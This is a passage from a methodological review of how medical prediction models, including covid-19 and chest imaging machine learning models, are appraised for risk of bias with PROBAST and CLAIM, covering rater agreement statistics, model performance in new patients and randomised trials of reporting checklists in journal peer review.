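| Xie | Patients in hospital | Death | Slightly miscalibrated in the British validation study |

The ISARIC model is the one a British team tested in nine regions. Xie's model qualified for the list through its result in the British validation study, and the other seven through their own development studies.

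The review's conclusion states that doctors can use QCovid to sort the general population by risk and that the other four models suit hospital patients. Elsewhere, the reviewers are more cautious and want further validation, preferably by independent teams, before anyone uses the models in practice. The cautious position is safer, because vaccination, new variants and better treatment all changed the risk of death after the models' developers had collected their data, and such changes mainly affect calibration.

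### The chest imaging review

Roberts and colleagues searched for papers from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that used machine learning on chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose covid-19 or predict its course. Most had not gone through peer review. The search found 2,212 studies, of which 415 remained after initial screening and 62 after a quality screen, according to *Novel Coronavirus SARS-CoV-2*, the University of Cambridge's announcement of the results.

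The quality screen worked differently for two kinds of papers. Deep learning papers had to meet a set of mandatory CLAIM items. Roberts later used the same approach with Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Review and recommendations for using artificial intelligence in intracoronary optical coherence tomography*, a review of AI for images taken inside the arteries of the heart. Reviewers excluded any deep learning paper that failed even one of eight mandatory items, then completed the full checklist for the rest. The mandatory items included the data source and training details. Sushentsev, Moreira Da Silva and colleagues (2022), in *Comparative performance of fully-automated and semi-automated artificial intelligence methods*, a review of prostate MRI that Roberts co-authored, also excluded papers for not explaining how they processed their images or chose their final model.

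Papers that fed radiomic features into conventional machine learning had to reach a minimum radiomics quality score. Papers can earn up to 36 points for, among other things, documenting the imaging protocol well, having several radiologists outline the lesion, reporting calibration and testing on outside data. The score therefore measures the quality of methods as well as reporting, whereas the CLAIM items cover only reporting.

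The reviewers then rated the remaining papers with PROBAST. Its questions about predictors were hard to answer for deep learning, because a network computes its own features from the pixels, and these are hard to interpret. Machine learning studies also typically split one dataset 80:20, which does not provide the external validation that PROBAST users look for.

Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the 62 models was of potential clinical use. According to the University of Cambridge, many teams had too few images, used data from unknown sources or tested a model on images from its own training set. Many papers gave too little detail for anyone to reproduce the results. Teams often worked without radiologists or other clinicians, which may explain why early models mostly used CT even though British hospitals relied much more on X-rays to diagnose COVID-19.

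### How the images misled the models

Duplicate images were one problem. People combined public datasets and released them under new names, creating what Roberts's team called "Frankenstein datasets". A team could train its model on dataset A and test it on dataset B without knowing that B contained part of A. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 images in B also appear in A, and the model gets all of these right but only 75% of the new ones. The team would then report an accuracy of 85% as external validation, ten points too high. Splitting the data by patient does not help if the merged dataset no longer identifies the patients.

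Several teams also used X-rays of adults for their covid-19 images and X-rays of children for their images without covid-19. A network can separate the two groups by chest size or bone development, without learning anything about the disease. Randomly splitting the data cannot expose this, because the test set has the same pattern. A model that recognised only adults would get an AUC of 1 on that test set, but in an emergency department for adults it would flag everyone and its AUC would be 0.5.

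The same thing can happen with any feature that differs between the groups. One early CT model in the Wynants and colleagues review had a C statistic of 0.996 in an external validation with cases from China and controls from the United States. Differences between the two countries' scanners or image settings could produce such a result on their own. Derek Driggs, a member of the Cambridge team, gave other examples in MIT Technology Review's *Hundreds of AI tools have been built to catch covid* (2021). His group trained a model on scans of patients who were either standing or lying down. Sicker patients were more likely to be lying down, so the model learned to predict severe disease from the patient's position. Other models learned to use the font in which certain hospitals labeled their scans.

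Driggs also criticized the labels in many datasets, which counted a scan as COVID-19 if a radiologist had diagnosed the disease from that scan. A model trained on those labels learns to reproduce the radiologist's judgments, and testing it against more of the same labels cannot reveal the radiologist's mistakes. A PCR test would have been a better reference standard because it does not depend on the image.

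CLAIM's mandatory items would not catch most of these faults. A paper that named its public dataset and fully described its training could pass the entry test even if all its controls were children. PROBAST's questions about participants and outcomes are better suited to finding such problems, if the reviewer knows or checks what the dataset contains.

### What the entry test leaves out

Excluding a paper for poor reporting does not show that its results are biased. Public accounts of the Cambridge findings lost this distinction. The university's announcement opens with a verdict on "more than 300" models, and MIT Technology Review reported that the team had looked at 415 tools and found none fit for clinical use. Only 62 reached the full appraisal. For most of the others, we can conclude only that readers could not tell how good they were.

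There is a reasonable argument for the entry test. A hospital cannot safely adopt a model if nobody can tell what data it came from, and another team cannot rebuild it without the training details. The test also reduces the work of full appraisal. Wynants and colleagues needed several dozen reviewers to rate every eligible study, while a smaller team using the entry test could concentrate on papers with enough detail to assess.

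But several of the mandatory items have little to do with bias. Leaving the learning rate out of a paper makes the network harder to reproduce but doesn't change its AUC. A strict entry test would also exclude a hospital's evaluation of a commercial product whose manufacturer had not disclosed the training details, even though that evaluation could have a low risk of bias and be more useful to other hospitals than another new model.

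The all-or-nothing rule also makes the result depend heavily on small omissions. Chen and colleagues excluded 41 of 76 deep learning papers, 21 of them for failing just one item. Allowing one omission would have raised the number of papers that passed from 35 to 56. But they no longer excluded papers for a low radiomics score, so one that scored 4 out of 36 went on to the full appraisal.

Of the 35 deep learning papers that passed the entry test, 25 still did not clearly report which patients they had included and excluded, and 28 left out patient demographics. Reviewers need these details to judge the participants domain of PROBAST, and only 5 of the 39 papers in the final set (the 35 plus four that used only conventional machine learning) were at low risk of bias in that domain. Because the test was meant to select papers that reviewers could appraise for bias, it should arguably have included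 those items.

Some of the ratings after the entry test are also questionable. Chen and colleagues rated the analysis as low risk in three papers that had split their data by image frame instead of by patient, although they themselves warn against splitting by frame. They used the 2019 version of PROBAST, which had no separate question on leakage.

The entry test also limits what can be concluded about the field, because the faults in the 62 well-documented papers may be more or less common in the papers that failed, and the review's data cannot show which. The living review, by contrast, recorded missing information as an "unclear" rating, which 32% of entries received for predictors. A less laborious solution would be to apply PROBAST to a random sample of the excluded papers and compare the results with those of the included papers.

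Reviews that used other filters reported very different numbers. Sushentsev and colleagues, who reviewed prostate research, passed 5 of 12 deep learning papers and 12 of 16 conventional ones, then rated 11 of the 17 as low risk. They used QUADAS-2, a diagnostic accuracy tool that has no questions on sample size or overfitting, so the better result does not show that prostate research was sounder than covid-19 research. *On the role of artificial intelligence in medical imaging of COVID-19*, which covered much the same literature as the Cambridge review, analysed 463 papers and singled out 12 as mature.

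### What later researchers did with the ratings

The title of the MIT Technology Review article adds that none of the tools helped. The two reviews did not measure this, because they appraised published papers and did not follow patients in hospitals that used the models. Wynants told the magazine that some hospitals were using covid-19 tools but that it was unclear which ones or how, partly because some hospitals had signed nondisclosure agreements with vendors. One company did not reply when she asked about its algorithms. She later found several published models by researchers with ties to the company, all at high risk of bias, but could not tell whether the company had used them in its product.

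The article appeared in July 2021, when the latest version of the living review covered 232 models and identified two as promising. The eight models in the review's final version made the blanket verdict out of date for prognosis, but not for imaging, because none of the eight is an imaging model.

The overall PROBAST rating was little help to researchers choosing which published models to test on new patients. *Clinical prediction models for mortality in patients with covid-19* started from the second update of the living review, in which every model of death from covid-19 was at high risk of bias in at least one domain, so excluding all high-risk models would have left none to test. The team instead excluded models that were at high risk in the participants domain, had poor applicability or used images. *Validation of prognostic models predicting mortality or ICU admission*, a study of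 patients in low- and middle-income countries, used the final update and excluded models at high risk in the participants or predictors domain.

Both teams therefore kept models whose only high risk-of-bias rating was for analysis. This is reasonable because a faulty analysis makes the published AUC unreliable, and a new validation replaces that AUC with a better estimate. A model developed on too few patients may well perform badly, but the new validation will reveal this. The second study also had to exclude models that needed blood markers missing from its data, and models that their developers had not fully published.

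Some of the Cambridge reviewers later reviewed federated learning studies. When Moons and colleagues presented PROBAST+AI, they cited the 381 new prognostic models as an example of how many models researchers produce for the same condition.

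## How machine learning studies score on PROBAST, and whether raters agree

In *Risk of bias in studies on prediction models developed using supervised machine learning techniques*, Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues (2021) examined studies from the two years before the pandemic, across all medical specialties, and found almost the same share at high risk of bias as the 90% for covid-19 models. This suggests that the covid-19 figure doesn't only reflect the hurry in which researchers built those models.

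### An audit of 152 studies

The reviewers searched PubMed for 2018 and 2019 and found 24,814 articles. They screened a random tenth of these and found 152 studies that developed a prediction model using a method other than regression, such as a random forest or a neural network. They excluded AI that reads images or signals, and models that used only genetic or molecular markers. Because the sample was random, the results should hold for similar studies from those years, within sampling error.

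The 152 papers described 1,429 models, an average of more than nine each. The reviewers used the 2019 version of PROBAST to rate one model per paper, either the one recommended in the paper or, if none was recommended, the one with the best discrimination. They rated 133 of these 152 models (88%) as being at high risk of bias. Nineteen papers also included an external validation, and 15 of those validations (79%) were at high risk. The share of models at high risk was 97% for diagnostic models and 82% for prognostic ones.

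As with the covid-19 models, most of the high ratings came from the analysis domain. It was at high risk for 84% of the models, compared with 24% for participants and 9% for predictors. The reviewers' answers to the analysis questions show why:

| Analysis question | Yes or probably yes | No or probably no | No information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enough participants with the outcome | 34% | 56% | 10% |
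| Predictors handled appropriately | 24% | 22% | 53% |
| All enrolled participants analysed | 55% | 19% | 26% |
| Missing data handled appropriately | 13% | 41% | 46% |
| Predictors not chosen by testing them one at a time | 66% | 18% | 15% |
| Censoring and similar complications handled | 41% | 23% | 36% |
| Appropriate performance measures | 10% | 30% | 60% |
| Overfitting accounted for | 50% | 39% | 11% |

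The reviewers judged sample size by the old rule of ten patients with the outcome per candidate parameter. Machine learning usually needs more, so the 56% is more likely to be too low than too high. Teams that failed the question on missing data had mostly dropped incomplete records or filled the gaps with a mean or median.

The unclear ratings in the last column limit what we can learn from the audit about methods. Only 15 of the 152 studies clearly used appropriate performance measures, but the reviewers could not tell for 91 others, often because the paper had no calibration table or plot. Some of those teams may have checked calibration without reporting it. Better reporting would let reviewers judge more of these studies, but nobody can predict how many would be rated "yes".

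### More recent reviews

Recent reviews mostly cover a single disease or setting, and their results vary enormously.

*Diagnostic Prediction Models for Primary Care, Based on AI and Electronic Health Records* (2025) rated nine of 15 studies at high risk of bias, six as unclear and none at low risk. Three of the nine were at high risk only in the participants domain, and their analysis was rated unclear. *Prediction models for mortality in patients with acute on chronic liver failure* (2026), which is not limited to machine learning, reports 1,417 PROBAST assessments, of which 1,410 were high risk. In about 90% of them, the study had not reported calibration.

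Three reviews from 2026 used PROBAST+AI. *Performance of AI in Predicting the Progression of Gestational Diabetes to Type 2 Diabetes* rates all ten of its studies as high risk. The included studies scored much better in *The Performance of Wearable Device–Based Artificial Intelligence in Detecting Depression* and in *Machine learning in neuroimaging for predicting H3K27M mutations in diffuse midline gliomas*, a review of models that predict a tumour mutation from brain scans.

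| Subject | Tool | Assessed | High | Unclear | Low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis in primary care | PROBAST | 15 studies | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| Death from liver failure | PROBAST | 1,417 assessments | 99.5% | 0% | 0.5% |
| Diabetes after pregnancy | PROBAST+AI | 10 studies | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Depression, from wearable devices (evaluation) | PROBAST+AI | 16 studies | 44% | 19% | 38% |
| Brain tumour mutation (evaluation) | PROBAST+AI | 16 studies | 12.5% | 56% | 31% |

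The last two reviews describe the quality of their studies as acceptable. That is generous for the tumour studies, since only five of the 16 evaluations were at low risk and most of the rest did not report enough for the reviewers to judge.

The reviewers followed different rules, so the table can't be used to rank research fields. The liver reviewers rated the participants domain as high risk in 66% of their assessments because the studies were retrospective. Andaur Navarro and colleagues also reviewed many studies of existing records, but they accepted the data source for 73% of the models. In *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (2026), one bad answer makes the whole domain high risk, and the lack of an external test set counts as a bad answer. Its reviewers recognised that this rule alone would put many studies at high risk, so they also report the ratings without it.

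Even reviewers of the same subject can reach opposite results. An earlier review of diabetes after pregnancy used the original PROBAST on 13 studies and found most of them at low risk. The 2026 reviewers attribute the difference to their use of PROBAST+AI and to the small overlap in studies (35%). The earlier team may also have been more lenient. Leniency is also the most likely reason that the review of cancer diagnosis models, which used both CREMLS and TRIPOD+AI, rated 89% of its studies as low risk while finding that many did not properly report their sample size calculations, predictors or data quality.

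These differences affect conclusions about patient care. In *Optimizing Intubation Prediction in Pneumonia Patients* (2026), for example, the reviewers lowered their confidence in the pooled evidence if the studies were rated at high risk of bias on PROBAST+AI, so a stricter team could have reached a more pessimistic conclusion from the same studies.

### Raters who assess the same studies

Several people have to rate the same papers independently to separate differences between raters from differences between studies. In *Large-scale validation of the prediction model risk of bias assessment Tool (PROBAST)* (Venema, Wessler and colleagues, 2021), two reviewers assessed each of 102 models, about half of them for stroke and the rest for other cardiovascular conditions. The reviewers gave the same overall rating 90% of the time, and their agreement on individual questions ranged from 49% to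 97%.

Ninety percent sounds excellent, but the kappa was only 0.33, which researchers usually call "fair". Cohen's kappa measures how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of agreement, and p_e is the share expected if each rater used each rating as often as they actually did but assigned them at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance.

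Suppose two raters assess 100 studies, and each rates 92 of them as high risk:

| | Rater B: high | Rater B: not high | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rater A: high** | 87 | 5 | 92 |
| **Rater A: not high** | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| **Total** | 92 | 8 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 90 of the 100 studies. If each had picked 92% of the studies at random to rate as high risk of bias, they would still have agreed on about 85 (0.92² + 0.08² = 0.853). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.853) / (1 − 0.853), or 0.32, nearly the same as in the real study. If each had instead rated half the studies as high risk and they had still agreed on 90, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be 0.80.

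Statisticians call this the kappa paradox, and some prefer measures that avoid it. Prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) fixes chance agreement at 50% when there are two categories, so it equals 2p_o − 1. Gwet's AC1 uses a chance estimate that shrinks when one category dominates. For the 100 studies above, PABAK is 0.80 and AC1 is 0.88, so agreement that is only "fair" by kappa is "almost perfect" by AC1.

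The low kappa reflects a real problem. Of the 13 studies in the example that at least one rater judged not to be at high risk, both raters agreed on only three. If rater A judges a study not to be at high risk, the chance that rater B does the same is three in eight. Someone who uses PROBAST to find the good studies needs raters to agree on these cases, and the 90% agreement figure doesn't show how often they disagree on them.

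The choice of measure also affects comparisons between groups of raters. The largest set of double ratings comes from the covid-19 models, where 27 pairs of assessors, all experts in prediction research or its review, rated 760 models. Their PABAK for the overall rating was 0.82 for model development and 0.78 for validation. Careful planning of how to answer the questions may have helped them agree. A PABAK of about 0.8 means that they agreed on roughly 85% to 91% of models, depending on whether two or three rating categories are counted. That is about as often as Venema and colleagues' two reviewers agreed, even though 0.8 is far higher than 0.33.

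### Where raters differ

Raw agreement can be poor too. In *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies*, Kaiser, Pfahlberg and colleagues (2023) recruited six raters who had never used PROBAST. They included epidemiologists, dermatologists and public health experts, a mix the researchers consider typical of review teams. The raters first assessed 20 studies using only the published guidance. They then discussed every question, settled their disagreements and wrote a manual with specific rules for melanoma studies before rating another 22.

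The table gives the averages over the 15 possible pairs of raters, before and after this training.

| Domain | Same rating | AC1 | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 53% → 62% | 0.36 → 0.46 | 0.17 → 0.40 |
| Predictors | 47% → 49% | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.02 → 0.17 |
| Outcome | 64% → 81% | 0.53 → 0.78 | 0.18 → 0.31 |
| Analysis | 40% → 52% | 0.14 → 0.30 | 0.13 → 0.29 |
| **Overall** | 38% → 61% | 0.10 → 0.47 | 0.13 → 0.26 |

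Before training, two raters gave the same overall rating to only 38% of studies, barely more than the third expected if they had picked low, unclear or high at random with equal probability. The kappa paradox cannot explain this, because raw agreement was itself low. It does explain the result for the outcome domain after training, where the raters agreed 81% of the time but kappa was only 0.31 because 85% of all ratings were "low". Melanoma has an established definition and a standard diagnosis, which left little room for disagreement in that domain. The analysis domain, which determines most overall ratings, had the lowest raw agreement before training. Agreement improved afterwards, but two trained raters still disagreed on nearly half of the studies.

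The training probably helped, but there was no untrained group for comparison, and the raters would have gained some skill just from practising on the first 20 studies. Kaiser and colleagues also point out that discussion can make the raters within a group agree more with each other. Another group might settle on different rules and apply them just as consistently, which would explain how two careful teams could reach such different results on diabetes after pregnancy. Some teams now train their raters extensively anyway. The protocol for *Critical appraisal of machine learning prognostic models for acute pancreatitis* (2024) describes six months of weekly meetings to discuss each question with examples.

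A broader study suggests that the melanoma raters were not unusual. *Systematic metareview of prediction studies demonstrates stable trends in bias* (Langenhuijsen, Janse and colleagues, 2023) collected PROBAST ratings from 139 systematic reviews. Kappa ranged from 0.04 to 0.26 for the domains and from −0.14 to 0.49 for individual questions. The same paradox affects these figures, so they don't show how often raters gave different answers.

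Raters disagree mainly because one of them overlooks a detail in the paper or because they interpret the same detail differently. Vague papers make both more likely. In a review of brain injury models, a third rater checked two of the studies, and every disagreement was between "no information" and "yes" or "probably yes". In each case, only one rater was willing to assume that the team had done something properly. The covid-19 raters' judgements often depended on sample size and on whether the people who determined the outcome knew the predictors, which papers seldom report.

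When the covid-19 raters met to resolve their differences, they changed answers to individual questions but never an overall rating. This is partly because, under PROBAST's rules, if one rater objects to the sample size and another to the handling of missing data, both will rate the study as high risk. Their overall ratings then match even though they disagree about what is wrong with the study. This may be why the covid-19 raters' agreement was higher on the overall rating than on the domains or individual questions. The melanoma raters, however, agreed more often on the outcome domain than on the overall rating, even after training. Moons and colleagues drew on this research when they revised the tool, but all of these agreement figures come from the 2019 version.

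### Do high-risk models do worse in new patients?

Raters could agree perfectly and still be wrong. If PROBAST identifies bias correctly, models rated at high risk of bias should show a larger drop from their published AUC than low-risk models when other researchers test them on new patients.

Venema and colleagues tested this on a registry of cardiovascular models published from 1990 to March 2015. Rating a model with the full tool took them up to an hour, so they chose six questions that a trained research assistant could answer in about 15 minutes. The questions covered the assessment of the outcome, the number of patients with the outcome per predictor, continuous predictors, missing data, selection of predictors one at a time, and correction for overfitting. One fault was enough for a high rating. On the 102 models that the two reviewers had already assessed, this short form identified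 96 of the 98 high-risk models and raised no false alarms. (It could not have raised any, because its questions were a subset of the full list.)

They then applied the short form to all 556 models in the registry that had at least one external validation. They rated 527 (95%) as high risk, 20 as low and nine as unclear. For 1,147 validations they could compare the AUC in new patients with the AUC at development. They measured the change as a percentage of the development AUC's distance above 0.5, the value for random guessing:

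change = (validation AUC − development AUC) / (development AUC − 0.5) × 100%

The loss is measured as a share of the AUC's margin above 0.5, so a fall from 0.70 to 0.60 is a loss of 50%. The median loss was 11.7% for models at high risk of bias and 0.9% for those at low risk. A published AUC of 0.80 would therefore fall to about 0.765 for a high-risk model and 0.797 for a low-risk one. After adjustment for differences between the models and between the validation studies, the gap between the two groups was 16.8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 6.1 to 27.6).

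This is the best evidence that PROBAST measures something real, but only 28 of the 1,147 validations were of models rated at low risk of bias. The registry's models are also old, and the result may not carry over to neural networks. Too few papers reported calibration in a usable form for Venema and colleagues to repeat the analysis on it, though calibration may be more sensitive to a badly built model.

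*Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?* (Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for models that predict recovery from brain injury. It used 245 validations of 18 models from ten development studies, two of which were at low risk of bias.

| Rating of development study | Validations | Median AUC at development | Median AUC in new patients | Median change |
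|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 139 | 0.78 | 0.80 | +8% |
| Unclear | 61 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0% |
| High | 45 | 0.86 | 0.79 | −18% |

Retel Helmrich and colleagues conclude that poor methods lead to poorer performance in new patients. Their own figures support a narrower conclusion. In new patients, the high-risk models had a median AUC of 0.79 and the low-risk models 0.80, so there was almost no difference. The gap was in the published figures, which were much higher for the high-risk models. A reader who distrusted those figures would have been right, but one who expected the low-risk models to rank patients much better would have been disappointed. (The comparison is rough, because researchers tested the models on different patients, and the worst results for high-risk models were worse than those for low-risk ones.)

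The result fits PROBAST+AI's separation of a model's quality from the bias in its evaluation, but the evidence on models at low risk of bias is also limited here. One family of models, IMPACT, accounts for 127 of the 139 low-risk validations. Those models did better in new patients, which good statistical methods cannot explain. A likelier reason is that the new patients were more varied, which makes them easier to rank by risk.

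### When almost every study is at high risk

The overall ratings may not help a hospital choose a model, because it could guess that a model is at high risk of bias before reading the paper. If the hospital picked ten models at random from Venema and colleagues' 556, there would be a 59% chance that all ten were at high risk.

PROBAST's rules make a high risk-of-bias rating likely. Suppose a competent team has a 95% chance of satisfying each of the 20 questions, independently of the others. It will satisfy all 20 only 36% of the time. Reviewers can forgive a fault they consider harmless, but many don't. The rules also hide progress, because a team that corrects three of its four faults usually still gets a high rating. Langenhuijsen and colleagues found ratings had stayed fairly stable over time. They suggest that this "ceiling effect" may be one reason, along with poor agreement between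 raters and the possibility that advice on methods has had no influence.

The main defence of PROBAST is that the studies really are as weak as their ratings suggest, and the evidence for that is strong. Andaur Navarro and colleagues found too few patients with the outcome in more than half of the models, and clearly adequate handling of missing data in only 13%. These numbers are alarming even without PROBAST's rule that one high-risk domain makes the whole study high risk. Reviewers using the tool also don't have to rate every study as high risk, as the reviews of wearable devices and brain tumours show.

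But this defence doesn't help the hospital choose, because even if all ten models deserve a high-risk rating, some will have worse faults than others. The validation results suggest that these differences matter. Among Venema and colleagues' high-risk models, the middle half of the results ranged from a 33% loss to a 2.6% gain, so at least a quarter of the validations showed an improvement. Models with fewer faults on the short form generally lost less. The answers to individual questions therefore contain useful information that the overall rating omits. Venema and colleagues suggest that an "intermediate" category might be worth exploring. Until someone tests one, a hospital would do better to compare the models' specific faults, and better still to look for a sound external validation.

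Researchers could test whether PROBAST is too strict or the studies are too weak by checking how models with a single fault perform in new patients. If their AUC and calibration drop no more than those of low-risk models, PROBAST is too strict. If they perform nearly as badly as models with five faults, the high-risk rating is justified. The comparison would need many more low-risk models than the 20 in the cardiovascular registry, and it should include recent machine learning models.

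Researchers could directly measure how much each fault inflates the AUC by building models on small samples from a very large dataset, deliberately introducing one fault at a time, and testing the models on the remaining patients. Collins and colleagues did something similar for sample size with their trauma data. Measuring each fault's effect this way could give PROBAST the weights it lacks.

Neither study would show how much of the variation between reviews comes from the raters. Measuring that would require a second team to rate the same papers without seeing the first team's answers. *From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026) would be a good review to start with, because its reviewers published their PROBAST+AI answers to every signalling question for all 169 studies.

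## Peer reviewers, journals and language models as users of the checklists

Editors and peer reviewers, unlike systematic reviewers, can get a paper changed before publication. Several journals have run randomised trials to test whether checklists help editors and reviewers do this, and researchers have begun testing whether language models can check papers instead.

### What journals ask for

Journal policies on checklists range from suggestions to conditions of submission. *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence* adopted CLAIM for the manuscripts it receives. *Citation and adherence to TRIPOD guidelines by published radiological prognostic models* covers 140 studies from three other radiology journals. Of these journals, only *European Radiology* mentioned TRIPOD in its instructions, which advised authors to consult the checklist but did not require a completed copy. Four of its 96 papers cited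 TRIPOD, compared with two of 42 in *Radiology*, so the advice made no visible difference. Only one of the 140 papers included a completed checklist, and that paper's adherence score was 52%, slightly below the median of 57%.

Editors do not always enforce a requirement either. *BMJ Open* requires a form for CONSORT, the reporting guideline for randomised trials, with each trial submission. Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, screened the journal's submissions and found that editors sometimes sent trials to reviewers without the form, which was missing from four of the 28 trial reports that editors had not rejected outright.

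Peer reviewers may get little guidance on how to use a checklist. In 2012, *Are Peer Reviewers Encouraged to Use Reporting Guidelines* reported that 46% of 41 sets of journal instructions to reviewers mentioned reporting guidelines. According to Blanco and colleagues, some journals leave the checking to reviewers, but editors generally think this goes beyond a reviewer's role. Some editors fear that reviewers who spend their time on missing items will say less about whether the research is new or important.

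Moons and colleagues propose that editors recommend or require a completed PROBAST+AI assessment with systematic reviews, and recommend the tool to peer reviewers of papers that develop or validate a model. They expect this to make peer review more efficient and to help reviewers tell authors which details are missing. That is plausible, but completing the assessment is a lot of work for a volunteer, since the tool has 34 signalling questions and many papers describe several models.

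Comparing journals that endorse a reporting guideline with journals that don't cannot establish whether endorsement improves reporting, because the two groups also differ in other ways, such as how carefully they edit. The results are also mixed. *Endorsements of five reporting guidelines for biomedical research* describes an early study in which reports of diagnostic accuracy improved most in journals that had adopted STARD, and a later systematic review of nine guidelines that was inconclusive.

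### Trials of checklists in peer review

A Spanish team led by Erik Cobo ran two of the earliest trials at *Medicina Clínica*, a medical weekly in Barcelona. *Statistical Reviewers Improve Reporting in Biomedical Articles* (2007) tested adding a statistician to the usual reviewers, suggesting reporting guidelines to them, or both. Reporting improved with the added statistician but not with the suggested guidelines.

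In their next trial, *Effect of using reporting guidelines during peer review* (2011), Cobo, Cortés and colleagues combined the two ideas. They randomised 92 papers that the journal was ready to return for revision. The usual reviews were all that 41 papers received, while the other 51 also received a review from a senior statistician, who compared the paper with the relevant guideline and asked for whatever was missing. These extra reviews averaged 13.5 requests and took about 70 minutes each to prepare. Three junior statisticians, who were not told which papers had received the extra review, rated the overall quality of each manuscript from 1 to 5 before and after revision.

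The extra review raised quality by 0.25 points (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.54), less than the 0.40 the team had hoped for. With it, 43% of papers improved, compared with 20% without it. Four papers in the control group received the extra review by mistake. Comparing papers by the reviews they actually received gives a clearer benefit of 0.33 points (0.03 to 0.63), but this comparison departs from the random allocation. The raters also guessed the right group for 62% of papers, so some may have favoured papers they thought had received the extra review. The extra review probably has a small benefit, but the trial does not establish this.

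A later meta-analysis, *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, combined two of this team's trials and concluded that checklists had no effect on manuscript quality. The estimated standardised difference was 0.19, with an interval from −0.22 to 0.61. Because that interval includes a useful improvement, the result is better described as inconclusive.

*Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) reports two larger trials of a measure that takes much less work. One covered reports of randomised trials at seven journals, including *The BMJ* and *PLOS Medicine*. The other covered trial protocols at *BMJ Open*, using SPIRIT, the guideline for protocols. For half of the manuscripts, the journal emailed each reviewer a list of the ten most important and poorly reported items, with a short description of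 each. The email asked reviewers to check these items and request any that were missing. Two assessors, who did not know which papers were in which group, counted how many of the ten items each published article reported adequately.

The trial by Blanco and colleagues tested more than a reminder. A researcher who knew CONSORT well used the manuscript authors' form to find the relevant passages and checked eight items against the text. The researcher then wrote the authors specific requests with examples of good reporting, which the editor sent with the peer reviews.

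| Trial | Papers analysed | What the journal added | Measure | Effect (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobo, 2011 | 92 | Statistician's review against a guideline | Quality from 1 to 5 | +0.25 (−0.05 to 0.54) |
| Blanco, 2020 | 24 | Expert's check of eight items | Items reported, 0 to 8 | +1.43 (0.31 to 2.58) |
| Speich, 2023, trial reports | 243 | Email to reviewers | Share of ten items reported | +2.7 points (−2.6 to 8.0) |
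| Speich, 2023, protocols | 178 | Email to reviewers | Share of ten items reported | +0.5 points (−5.2 to 6.3) |

The email trials are the most informative of these. The smallest effect the researchers considered relevant was a gain of ten points, or one extra item per paper, and the intervals from both trials exclude it. A journal can therefore expect little benefit from sending such reminders.

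The result for the expert is promising but much less secure, because it comes from one person working on 12 papers at one journal. The journal rejected six of the 24 papers after review, so these had no revised version to score. Blanco and colleagues gave each of them eight minus its original score, reasoning that rejecting a badly reported trial is a success for the journal. A rejected paper that had reported two items therefore counted as reporting six. Each group had three rejected papers, so the rule does not obviously favour either, but a quarter of the final scores come from this rule rather than from a revised paper.

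None of these trials concerned AI papers. Speich's and Blanco's teams studied reports and protocols of clinical trials, and most of the papers in the 2011 Cobo trial were observational studies. Reviewers of AI papers may know TRIPOD+AI less well than reviewers of clinical trials know CONSORT, first published in 1996. They could then learn more from a reminder, or find it harder to act on.

### Why reminders achieve so little

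Ramirez, Chiaborelli and colleagues (2025), in *Do peer reviewers comment on reporting items as instructed by the journal*, read the reviewers' reports on 533 of the manuscripts from the two email trials. The journal's email reminder increased requests for clarification. At least one reviewer asked about 21.1% of the ten items with the reminder and 13.1% without it, a difference of 8.0 percentage points (4.9 to 11.1).

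Ramirez and colleagues report that this difference fell to 4.2 points when they counted only requests on papers later published, and to 2.6 points when they counted only requests the authors met. They conclude that rejected papers and unmet requests diluted the effect.

Rejected papers are a poor explanation because the original trials measured reporting only in published articles. The figure of 4.2 is low because it divides requests on published papers by the items in all papers, including rejected ones. Dividing by the items in the 302 published papers gives 20.5% with the reminder and 13.0% without it, nearly the same gap as before. The shares of items that reviewers raised and authors then reported adequately are 11.5% and 6.9%. This difference of 4.6 points, or about half an item per paper, falls within both original trials' confidence intervals. The reminder may have had an effect too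 small for the trials to detect.

Authors adequately reported only 55% of the items that reviewers had asked for, and the journals published the papers anyway. Ramirez and colleagues recommend that journal staff check whether authors have dealt with each request.

Reviewers also missed most of the gaps. In the protocol trial, reviewers who had received the list asked about 21% of the items, but 54% were still inadequately reported in the published versions. Speich and colleagues suggest that reviewers, who are unpaid and busy, may be unwilling to take on another task. They add that reviewers usually come from the same field as the authors and may know no more about reporting guidelines than the authors do.

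Blanco's expert took 87 minutes per paper to check eight items. At that rate, checking the 27 main items of TRIPOD+AI would take nearly five hours, though this is probably an overestimate because some of the 87 minutes went on reading the paper, which a checker does only once. The 136 elements in the adherence tool by de Kanter and colleagues give a better idea of the work involved than a one-page form does.

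A completed form can also give false reassurance if nobody compares it with the text, as Kocak's check of CLAIM forms showed. Reviewers can also be too generous. In the email trials, at least one reviewer wrote that all items were adequately reported for 14.3% of manuscripts in the reminder group and 4.5% in the control group. Some of those reviewers were probably wrong, given how much was missing from the published articles.

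Some requests come too late for authors to satisfy. In Cobo and colleagues' 2011 trial, authors followed guideline-based requests less closely than those in ordinary reviews. The statistician had asked about sample size in nearly every observational study, typically requesting the reasons for it. A team that never had a reason can only admit this or make one up. Cobo and colleagues conclude that authors need to know the guidelines when they design a study. Giving them the guideline at the writing stage may not be enough. Struthers, Harwood and colleagues (2025), in *There is no reliable evidence that providing authors with customized article templates*, compared writing templates that included guideline items with simple advice on which guideline to use, and found no reliable evidence that the templates made reports more complete.

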